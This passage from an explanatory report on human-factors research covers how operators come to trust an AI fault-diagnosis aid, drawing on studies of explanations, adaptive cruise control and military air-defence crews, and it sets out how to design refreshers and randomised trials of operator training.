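Displays other than heatmaps can also make people agree more with an aid. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With the fuller display, people decided faster and accepted more of the correct advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though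 the display showed signs of the aid's errors, such as a missing rain symbol.

| Task | Advice that was wrong | Effect of the explanation when advice was right | Effect when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 16% | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Logic questions | 35% | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Vehicle missions | 25% | Accepted more often | No difference |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | Accepted 82.1% instead of 72.4% | Rejected 50.8% instead of 57.7% |
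| Circuit boards | 2.5% | Accepted 98.6% instead of 93.5% | Rejected 96.9% instead of 86.4% |

(The shares of wrong advice for the X-rays and circuit boards follow from the AI's published accuracy.)

An experiment on diagnosing anomalies is closer to the plant's work. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and each person worked one session with explanations and one without. People performed better, trusted the agent more and felt more confident with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust, though with only about ten people at each accuracy level, the study could easily have missed one.

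### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation can also change people's decisions without their reading much of it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Some also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The researchers analysed 283 people's decisions.

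The researchers had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. 87% of the people who saw it did not obey. Some may have read the instruction and refused, and the researchers admit that they made it too hard to notice. But the decision times also suggest that people read little, since participants spent less than five seconds on 45% of their final decisions. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and it always agreed in the test with the hidden instruction.

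People switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and in 34% where it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. These breakdowns are exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues had planned the study to answer other questions.

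The finding about agreement matters most for the plant. A drifted sensor gives the operator and the aid the same false reading, so she may suspect the pump before the aid names it. When the aid then agrees with her, she has little reason to read the explanation, even though she needs its warning.

### Why the results differ

The other results don't support expertise as the explanation for why the factory workers did so well. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no training in inspection, and the heatmap improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. The radiologists had an average of more than 13 years' experience and still overruled no more of the wrong advice. A weak comparison group can't explain the difference either, because the factory workers without a heatmap also had the AI's confidence score.

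A more likely explanation is that the heatmap gave the factory workers a spot to check, which they could compare with a picture of a good board in a few seconds. A radiologist could also look at the marked spot, but she had no picture of the same patient's healthy chest to compare it with. Highlighted words in a beer review show why the AI chose its answer but give the reader no new evidence about whether it was right. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every wrong option, so a wrong recommendation came with as good an argument as a correct one.

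The vehicle display fits this account less well, since it did show where the aid had gone wrong. But people had 25 seconds to compare three graphs with the symbols on a map, and few may have thought it worth the effort when the advice was usually right. None of the experiments varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same, so this is still a guess.

The AI's error rate also matters, because an explanation that simply makes people agree more will improve results if the AI is usually right. With the heatmap, the radiologists accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the correct advice and rejected 6.9 points less of the wrong advice. The AI was right about 90% of the X-rays, so the heatmap raised the share of all X-rays they judged correctly by about 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8 points. In the plant's drift cases, where the aid is right only 55% of the time, the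 same two changes would add about 2 points. They would make results worse if the aid were right less than about 42% of the time.

The results for wrong advice are the least reliable part of the inspection experiments because the AI seems to have been wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. A few unusual pictures could have made the heatmap look better or worse at revealing errors than it is.

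### What to leave on the plant's screen

The plant's trainer can apply these findings to each line of the explanation. Any warning that changes what the operator should do already has a place on the main screen. He should also keep any line that points to evidence the operator can check quickly, and remove any that only makes the diagnosis more convincing.

| Part of the explanation | Where it belongs | Reason |
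|---|---|---|
| "Flow sensor not checked" | Beside every pump diagnosis | She cannot see this for herself |
| Chart of downstream pressure | Beside every pump diagnosis | Pressure shows whether the pump is really failing |
| "Almost half of these diagnoses are wrong. Make your own and ask for a sensor check." | On the main screen, late in a long run when flow is low and pressure is normal | It changes what she should do |
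| "Flow has fallen but heater power has not" | In the record for review after the shift | It is equally true of a failing pump and a drifted sensor |
| How the aid matches faults, and the full list of failure modes | In training and reference material | It takes too long to read during a fault |

Moving the fourth line may annoy operators who like to know why the aid chose the pump. They can still read the line after the shift, or on request if the developer keeps it in a deeper layer.

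The developer might suggest showing the warning whenever the aid is unsure. A second experiment by Dutta's group, on simulated spacecraft faults, provides some support for this. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) compared rough likelihoods in words with numerical likelihoods and a detailed justification. The detailed version helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain. So when two faults match the readings almost equally well, the screen could show both, along with the reading that would distinguish them.

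A warning based on the aid's confidence would not work for sensor drift, though, because the false flow reading may match past pump failures so closely that the aid is confident and wrong. Confidence labels also did not improve decisions overall in the vehicle study. When the label showed lower confidence, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. The developer should instead trigger the warning from the length of the run, the flow and the downstream pressure, which the plant already measures.

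Before deciding what the screen will show, the trainer can test a line of explanatory text by giving operators the same mix of right and wrong diagnoses on the simulator with and without it. If operators accept more right and more wrong diagnoses with the line, it is only making them trust the diagnoses more, not judge them better. If removing it makes no difference, the trainer can leave it out and use the space for the pressure chart.

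## Continuing familiarisation after training

After the simulator sessions end, the operator works with the aid every shift, and her beliefs about it keep changing with or without further training. Some of the most useful studies of this followed drivers with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control isn't a decision aid, because it acts by itself instead of giving advice, but the driver, like the plant operator, has to know which situations the system can't handle.

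### Warnings that nothing confirms

In 2013, Beggiato and Krems reported an experiment in which 51 people drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. Everyone had the same cruise control, but each of three groups of 17 had read a different description of it. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, summarises the results.

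| Description | Trust and acceptance over the three drives |
|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily |
| Left out the system's problems | Fell steadily, with no recovery |
| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose |

With use, the groups' beliefs about the system converged on those of the correctly informed group. Drivers also had a visual side task, and the researchers took a pause in it as a sign that the driver expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers paused the task before a situation the system might not handle, while those who had read nothing about the problems did so only after encountering one. Drivers given the third description, which included invented problems, were already less alert to those problems by the second drive.

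That last result isn't worrying in itself, because forgetting an invented problem makes a person's mental model more accurate. But a driver cannot tell a false warning from a true warning about something rare, because nothing happens in either case.

A second study used real limitations. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, in which each session adds less than the one before. In its usual form, the time a task takes in session *n* is

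T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

where *b* reflects how fast the person learns. If *b* were 0.3, the second session would take 19% less time than the first, but the tenth would take only 3% less than the ninth. The drivers' curves levelled off after the fifth session, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and did not decline afterwards.

Yet the limitations that drivers had read about but never met tended to disappear from their mental models. Driving one route ten times makes this more likely, because drivers never meet the limitations that do not arise on that route. A plant operator who works the same unit every shift is in a similar position. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of the limitations periodically, and the thesis adds that users need most of their help at the start.

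### Half a year with a new car

For *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited drivers who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. Over 24 weeks of using their own cars, 37 of these drivers took the same test six times. It had eight questions on what the system does and 15 on its limitations.

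| Week | Correct on what it does | Correct on its limitations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

(Confidence is the average rating as a share of the highest possible one, so it is not directly comparable with the scores.)

Drivers' test scores on the limitations rose by 8.4 percentage points, and seven of those points came in the first four weeks. This gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and taking the same test repeatedly may have contributed to it. Their confidence rose clearly (p < 0.001) and was still rising slowly after their knowledge had stopped improving.

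The researchers sorted the drivers by their final scores and confidence. Twelve of the 37 finished with weak knowledge and high confidence, averaging 67% correct. Their scores had fallen by 3.6 points since the first test, while their confidence had risen by 18.5. Sorting people by their final results exaggerates such declines, because anyone who did unusually badly on the last test lands in a weak group. Even so, about a third of the drivers finished training with high confidence and substantial gaps in their knowledge.

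Six months of driving also taught people less than training did. An earlier experiment in the same research programme had used screening and training to form one group with strong mental models and another with weak ones. The new owners' final scores fell between the two. When 27 of the owners drove in a simulator, they reacted more slowly than the strong group to a slow motorcycle that the cruise control did not respond to. The owners and the strong group did not differ significantly in the other two situations compared.

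What people encounter may matter more than how long they drive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes a study of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in which 16 novices each had four simulator sessions about a week apart. Some encountered only routine difficulties, such as slow traffic ahead. The others also encountered rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The first group needed all four sessions to reach the understanding that the second had after one. However, the second group also encountered more difficulties in total, so the rarity of the events may not explain the whole difference, and the sample was very small.

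Drivers also seem to learn from experiencing an outright failure. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' mental models became more accurate afterwards. Drivers' reactions to the failure depended on their mental model of the system, but not on how much they trusted it.

### First impressions of a decision aid

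People can revise their opinion of a decision aid after every recommendation. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr and colleagues (2023) studied how trust develops over a series of legal decisions made with AI advice. They varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations sounded human. In a 2024 follow-up, people estimated the jail term in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with AI advice. They trusted the AI and relied on it more when it was more accurate, and those who trusted the AI in earlier cases tended to trust it in later ones.

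Twenty cases is about a week's work for an operator who sees four diagnoses a shift, so these experiments cover only the start of an operator's experience with an aid. That early experience can have lasting effects. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite work by Nourani and colleagues, among others, in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to rely on it too little later. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, an early failure was useful because people kept checking the diagnoses even as their trust returned. Lower trust helps when it makes people check the readings, but does harm when they reject the advice without checking. The effect of error timing is still far from settled. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust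 in AI Image Classification*, wrote that little was known about it when they began their study of 364 people.

In the plant, an operator's first impression of the aid depends on when she starts using it. About one of the first 20 diagnoses she sees from it will be wrong if they come early in a production run, but about nine will be wrong if they all come late in a long run, after the flow sensor has drifted. Neither set is typical of the aid's performance, and the trainer can correct either impression by showing her its record over a full year.

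Research on clinicians provides less evidence about later months of use than the number of studies suggests. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. A trial that does not examine this cannot measure the habituation effect, which is the difference in outcome between a person who has long used an aid and one who uses it for the first time.

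Surveys can record working operators' expectations, which may differ from what happens in use. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), by researchers at Antwerp, surveyed 66 captains, ships' officers, students and other maritime professionals. Some feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. The survey was open from December 2025 to mid-April 2026, but each person completed it in one sitting, so it did not follow anyone over weeks of use.

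### One failure in 500 diagnoses

Arithmetic alone explains much of why experience teaches rare failures poorly. Suppose the aid fails in a particular way in one diagnosis out of 500, at random. The chance that any one diagnosis is free of this failure is 499/500, or 0.998, and the chance that an operator sees *n* diagnoses without meeting it is

P(none) = 0.998ⁿ

An operator who sees 20 diagnoses a week for 43 working weeks sees 860 in a year. If the failure occurs in 0.2% of diagnoses, she has about an 18% chance (0.998⁸⁶⁰) of not encountering it that year. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

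| Failure rate | Chance of meeting none in 8 weeks (160 diagnoses) | Chance of meeting none in a year (860 diagnoses) | Diagnoses needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4% | Under 0.1% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 73% | 18% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 92% | 65% | 5,990 |

At her pace, 5,990 diagnoses would take seven years.

In practice, the position is worse, because an operator can meet a failure without learning from it. She may switch to the spare pump on a wrong diagnosis and never hear that the first pump was sound. If she discovers only half the failures she meets, a failure rate of one in 500 is effectively one in 1,000 for learning, and her chance of learning nothing from a year's work rises from 18% to 42%. Failures may also come in clusters. If a faulty batch of sensors causes them all in a single fortnight, an operator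 on leave at the time will miss them all.

But together, twenty operators who each handle 860 separate diagnoses a year will meet about 34 such failures, even though three or four of them will meet none. The easiest way to continue familiarisation is therefore to share those cases. When the maintenance crew finds the true cause of a fault, someone should tell the operator who handled it and include the case in the next shift briefing if the aid was wrong.

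### Setting the refresher interval

How often to repeat the training depends on how long operators remember a failure that they don't encounter at work. Beggiato's road study suggests that unused knowledge can fade within two months, so repeating the training every eight weeks is a reasonable first guess. That interval may be shorter than necessary, because the drivers in the study had only read a manual, and an operator who has been caught out by a failure on the simulator will probably remember it for longer.

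The table then shows which failures need a refresher. Within eight weeks, almost every operator will meet a failure that affects one diagnosis in 50, so operators will be reminded of it in live work, provided someone tells them when the aid was wrong. Anything rarer goes on the refresher list, along with any failure that could damage the reactor. The trainer should put borderline cases on the list too, because he knows the rates only roughly. Four failures in 2,000 test cases suggest a rate of one in 500, but the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 200 and one in 1,800.

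Reminders about sensor drift need different timing. The false pump diagnosis accounts for about one diagnosis in nine overall, but it occurs only late in long runs, so after a month of short runs the whole crew may be out of practice at recognising it. A reminder at the shift handover, once a run has lasted long enough for deposits to build up, will help more than one on a fixed date.

A refresher can be short. Each operator might judge six recorded diagnoses at the start of a shift, including a rare failure and a similar case in which the aid was right. Six answers reveal little about one operator, but 20 operators give 120 answers, enough for a useful estimate of the crew's d′. If d′ has held up since training, the trainer can try an interval of 16 weeks between refreshers, but if it has dropped, he should shorten the interval to four.

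Frequent reminders of failure might make operators distrust the aid. In the simulator study, the drivers who had read about extra problems regained their trust, and Beggiato's thesis concludes that users are better off with more information in the long run. This is only partly reassuring, because those drivers regained trust while they were forgetting the warnings, and refreshers are meant to prevent forgetting. The trainer should therefore begin each refresher with the number of diagnoses the aid has got right and wrong since the last one.

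### When the aid changes

An operator's knowledge can also go out of date when the developer updates the aid. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the person and the AI less accurate together, if the new version makes errors in cases where the person had learned to trust the old one.

In the invented plant example, the developer adds a check on the flow sensor. This raises the aid's accuracy on drift cases from 55% to 90% but lowers it on ordinary cases from 95% to 90%. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, and the supplier announces an improvement.

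An operator who had learned to override the old version in every drift case, and was right in 75% of those, was right in 90% of all cases. If nobody tells her about the change, she goes on overriding the aid in drift cases and following it in the rest. Her accuracy is now

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 75% ≈ 86%

The aid's accuracy has risen by five percentage points, while hers has fallen by almost four. Even if the trainer persuades her to follow the new version every time, she only gets back to 90%. To do better than before, she has to know which ordinary diagnoses have become unreliable.

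Bansal and colleagues measure the problem by an update's compatibility, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the update gets wrong 100 of the 1,700 test cases that the aid used to get right, its compatibility is 1,600/1,700, or 94%. Before installing an update, the plant should ask the supplier for that figure and for the 100 cases themselves, because the trainer has to add them to the training list. Developers can also train a new version to avoid such errors. This usually makes it somewhat less accurate, but a plant with many experienced operators may prefer that version.

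Suppliers don't always explain what has changed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two examples. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help keep it stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US accident investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed they would. In December 2023, Tesla sent two million cars a software update with new alerts and controls for their steering automation. Drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. Both systems control a vehicle directly, so their failures are more immediate than a bad pump diagnosis, but the plant's operators could just as easily learn of an update from a line of release notes.

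Operators can also carry expectations from one aid to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which people who had first used a more capable automated system brought their level of trust in it to the systems they used later. An operator who transfers from a plant with a better aid therefore needs the briefing as much as a new recruit does.

### The Patriot and AEGIS crews

Whether familiarisation continues for years after training depends on the organisation. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army and the US Navy, which took different approaches to very similar machines. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire by themselves. In their less automatic modes, they act as decision aids, identifying threats and leaving the crew to decide whether to fire.

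Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. The system had also been regarded as a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a human operator made a commission error by confirming the attack on a wrongly identified target.

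The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact, and can do so manually even when AEGIS is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty, and describes their training as "a never-ending process".

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The researchers take this as evidence that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress.

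The dates make that conclusion doubtful. The manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained, and the Navy may have written parts of it in response. The Vincennes was also one of the first ships to carry AEGIS. The two organisations have had only a handful of accidents between them, Patriot and AEGIS crews face different threats, and nobody has compared accident rates per engagement, so the comparison cannot show which approach is safer. The Patriot half is more convincing, because the guidance, the drills and the memory of earlier success all pushed Patriot crews towards accepting the system's output.

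A plant could drift the same way unintentionally. If managers praise operators for clearing faults quickly, operators can earn that praise fastest by accepting the aid's diagnosis. If the aid is right in every drill, they learn to wait for its answer. Managers can counter this by having operators diagnose one fault a week before they see the aid's answer, and by never penalising anyone for the time a sensor check takes. Some refresher cases should resemble the Vincennes incident, with several alarms sounding, an operator who already has a theory, and an aid that is right.

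## Testing whether a training programme works

Suppose the plant's 20 operators take the d′ test before the programme and again after six months of live work, and their average score rises from 0.6 to 1.2. This doesn't show that the trainer's explanations worked, because the operators have also practised on dozens of cases, used the aid every shift and become familiar with the test, and any of these could have raised the score. They may also have scored 1.5 in their first week with the aid and slipped since, which the two averages wouldn't show. To tell these possibilities apart, the trainer needs to assign operators at random to groups that differ in only one respect.

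### Four effects of having an aid

Wang and Baiocchi distinguish an aid's effect on first use from its effect after long use. They define four effects, each comparing average outcomes at the same moment under two histories. In the table, Y is the share of diagnoses that operators get right in month six. The first number in brackets shows whether they had the aid in every earlier month (1) or in none of them (0), and the second shows whether they have it now. The percentages are invented.

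| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Long-time users with people who never had the aid | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 77% − 75% = +2 |
| Immediate (δ) | First-time users with people who never had it | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 81% − 75% = +6 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Long-time users with first-time users | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 77% − 81% = −4 |
| Skilling (λ) | Long-time users who have just lost the aid with people who never had it | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 72% − 75% = −3 |

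The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for first-time users cancels out:

δ + Δ = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = τ

In the example, 6 − 4 = 2. A manager who saw only the +2 might decide the aid was barely worth its price. The other figures suggest that it helped a good deal at first and that operators have since got worse at using it, a decline that a trainer may be able to reverse.

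Wang and Baiocchi recommend regular extra training for this pattern, along with interviews to find out whether people have come to trust the algorithm too much or to ignore it. The operators in this plant have probably started to ignore good advice. The aid is right 85% of the time, so if they had accepted more of its advice, their accuracy should have moved towards 85% rather than fallen to 77%.

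The sum does not include the skilling effect, which is −3. The negative value means that operators would diagnose faults worse during an outage of the aid than if the plant had never bought it, so they need regular practice without the aid.

An aid can also do harm at first and help once people have learned to use it. For such cases, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before live use, so that people get through the learning period before their decisions count.

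The formulas also help explain a change over time. Suppose the global effect fell from +7 in month one, before anyone had time to habituate, to +2 in month six, while the immediate effect fell from +7 to +6. Habituation then accounts for four of the five points lost. The other point comes from the fall in the immediate effect, perhaps because the plant changed its raw material and this caused new faults that the aid handles less well. More training on the aid's old failures would not recover that point.

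### What most trials leave out

Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review (18.6%) dealt with such changes, although every trial had people use an algorithm more than once. The trials appeared between January 2023 and June 2026, and about three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each, which is less than two weeks' work for an operator who sees 20 diagnoses a week.

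The count of 51 is approximate. An AI search tool called Elicit screened the papers and extracted the details, which one person then checked. She changed the tool's entry on repeated use for 36 trials. She could not have caught a relevant paper that the tool had discarded.

### Staggered starts and stops

In 52 of the trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so each person had the algorithm for some cases and not for others. This design requires few people, but the results can mislead if using the algorithm changes how people work. Someone judging a case without the algorithm has already been influenced by it on earlier cases, and someone judging with it has used it less than a real user would have.

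Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of the error for several simple models of behaviour. In one, people making yes-or-no decisions agree with the algorithm more the longer they use it. The error in the global effect then approaches

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions with the algorithm, μ is its accuracy and β is how much long use raises the chance that people agree with it. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.85 and β = 0.2, the trial would understate the effect by seven percentage points.

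They propose a "stepped double wedge" design instead. Some people have the aid throughout and some never have it. Others start without it and receive it in a later month, while a fourth set starts with it and loses it in a later month. In month four of a five-month trial, the researchers could compare these operators:

- those who have had the aid every month so far, and those who have never had it, for the global effect
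- those who receive it that month, and those who have never had it, for the immediate effect
- those who have had it every month, and those who receive it that month, for the habituation effect
- those who lose it that month, and those who have never had it, for the skilling effect.

The design builds on *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which is about measuring effects that fade, as when customers gradually start to ignore promotional mail. Wang and Baiocchi added the staggered stops and the two groups whose access never changes.

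The design's drawback is that it needs many people. For 20 people and five months, Wang and Baiocchi's formula gives about three people who never have the aid, two or three who always have it, roughly two for each start date and one or two for each stop date, so one careless operator could decide a comparison. In their simulations of growing agreement, the double wedge needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising decisions did when β was 0.2, and about 3,700 when β was 0.05. To estimate only the global effect, it is more efficient to give half the people the aid and the other half nothing.

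The method also assumes that the aid stays the same and that people don't influence each other. The second assumption is unrealistic for operators who share a control room. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such cases. The plant could join such a trial across a large company but could not run one alone.

### A trial of explanation training

The four effects describe what an aid does to people. The trainer wants to know what his explanations do for operators who will all have the aid, so he has to randomise the training instead. Three groups would answer most of his questions:

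- The explanation group reads the briefing, works through cases with explanations and discusses why the aid failed.
- The practice group spends the same time on the same cases and learns the right answers, but hears nothing about how the aid works or why it fails.
- The third group receives the plant's ordinary instruction, such as the supplier's manual and a demonstration.

Studies often omit the middle group, which uses the aid without explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe a well-known experiment in which anaesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen better with an AI that explained itself than with no AI. The experiment could not show whether the explanations helped, because nobody used the AI without them. In their own experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues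 also gave people random or irrelevant explanations, to check whether any benefit came from the content. Similarly, the plant's trainer could fill the practice group's spare time with a talk on the history of the pumps.

All the operators then judge new cases on the simulator, some with failure modes from the lessons and some with an untaught one. The untaught failure mode should be invented and built only into the simulator's copy of the aid, so that nobody starts live work unaware of a real one. Eight weeks later, the operators take a second test with fresh cases. Until then, everyone works with the same warnings on the live screen. After that test, the other two groups receive the explanations.

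| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Explanation and practice groups, straight after training | Does explaining the aid add anything to practising with it? |
| Practice and ordinary groups | Do practice and the extra time help? |
| Explanation and ordinary groups | Is the whole programme better than what the plant does now? |
| Explanation and practice groups, on the untaught failure | Does explanation help with errors that nobody predicted? |
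| Explanation and practice groups, after eight weeks | Does the benefit last? |
| All three groups, on correct diagnoses | Has training made operators reject good advice? |

To test whether explanation prevents habituation, the trainer also has to stagger when operators receive the aid. The trainer can then compare long-time users with new users who had the same lessons, which gives the habituation effect for each kind of training. If the effect is −4 points after practice and −1 after explanation, explanation has prevented three quarters of the decline. This design needs far more operators because it splits each training group again by start date.

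A small plant might prefer to randomise the lesson after each case. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), every student in a psychotherapy class practised with an AI simulation. After each session, the system chose at random whether the student received AI feedback, and whether she reflected on the whole session or on individual utterances. Because everyone practised, the researchers could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. The plant's trainer could explain the aid's error after a random half of the cases and see how trainees do on the next one. But a trainee who has heard about sensor drift will still know about it in the next case, so this method is better for comparing styles of feedback than for judging the whole programme.

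### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the explanation and practice groups have ten operators each, and the test includes only two wrong diagnoses. The explanation group catches 70% of them (14 of 20) and the practice group catches 50% (10 of 20), which looks like a large benefit. To find the margin of error, the trainer first estimates how much one operator's score varies:

V = s² + [p(1 − p) − s²] / k

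Here p is the share of errors that the group catches, k is the number of errors in the test, and s is how much operators' true ability varies. If s is 0.15, V is 0.116 for the explanation group and 0.136 for the practice group. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then approximately

1.96 × √[(0.116 + 0.136) / 10] = 0.31

The benefit of explanation could therefore be anywhere from −11 to +51 percentage points. The next table gives the margin for longer tests and larger groups, assuming the same catch rates.

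| Wrong diagnoses per operator | 10 operators per group | 40 operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±31 points | ±16 points |
| 5 | ±22 points | ±11 points |
| 10 | ±18 points | ±9 points |
| 20 | ±16 points | ±8 points |

If each operator judged 20 errors, the trainer could only just tell that a 20-point difference between groups of ten was not due to chance. If he treated each group's 200 judgements as coming from 200 different people, he would get a margin of ±9 points instead of ±16 and be too sure of his result. He should therefore calculate one score for each operator and compare the scores.

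Even these margins apply only to the errors used in the test. If every operator sees the same two false pump diagnoses, and both are unusually obvious, testing more operators will not correct for that. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same cases, adding people raises a study's chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which may be low if there are few cases. The trainer can reduce the problem by drawing each operator's errors at random from a larger pool.

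The test should place the AI's errors at random. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes participants solving 30 mazes with an AI that was wrong on exactly six, in random positions. The researchers used half as many mazes at the hardest level, where explanations reduced over-reliance, because each took so long. That would leave about three errors per person.

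A realistic error rate makes the test very long. The plant's aid is wrong 15% of the time, so 20 errors would require about 133 diagnoses. At the pace of the Berlin simulation, that would take almost 16 hours. Making half the diagnoses wrong would shorten the test, but operators might become unusually suspicious. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines how such choices affect results. In one of its experiments, changing the threshold for a positive prediction changed the algorithm's measured effect on modelled judges' decisions. The trainer could use a short test with many errors to measure what operators know, and a simulated shift at the real error rate to see whether they use that knowledge.

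### When the cases or the people are wrong

Amarasinghe and colleagues show that the choice of cases can matter. An earlier study had found that explanations made three professional fraud analysts more accurate, but half the transactions in it were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same analysts on new transactions with fraud at its real rate of 15%, let them refer doubtful ones to a senior colleague, and measured the money lost instead of the number of mistakes. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear which change explains the different result. They collected 500 decisions in each condition, but three analysts are too few to support strong conclusions about analysts in general.

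The plant should also consider how much damage each kind of mistake does. Overlooking a clogged heater does more damage than switching pumps needlessly, but a programme that prevented needless switching and made operators more likely to overlook clogged heaters could still raise the average score.

Reusing training cases in the test would also exaggerate the programme's benefit, because trainees could flag the cases they remember without having learned the rule.

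Students are easier to recruit than operators, but they respond to advice differently. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for injuries on X-rays. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Each person judged only three examinations, so the last two figures are rough. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* also found that trainees and fully trained clinicians differed in how they responded to right and wrong advice (p = 0.031).

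*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger difference, which Dratsch and colleagues found in an experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

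The three groups of radiologists would have scored almost the same if the test had included only correct suggestions. Training people to check the suggestions could help the inexperienced group more, so a trial on students could overstate the training's benefit for operators with ten years in the plant. But the experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the cases with incorrect suggestions, so the plant cannot assume that its experienced operators have nothing to learn. The trainer can try out his materials on students, then run the trial with operators.

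### When the outcome is wrong

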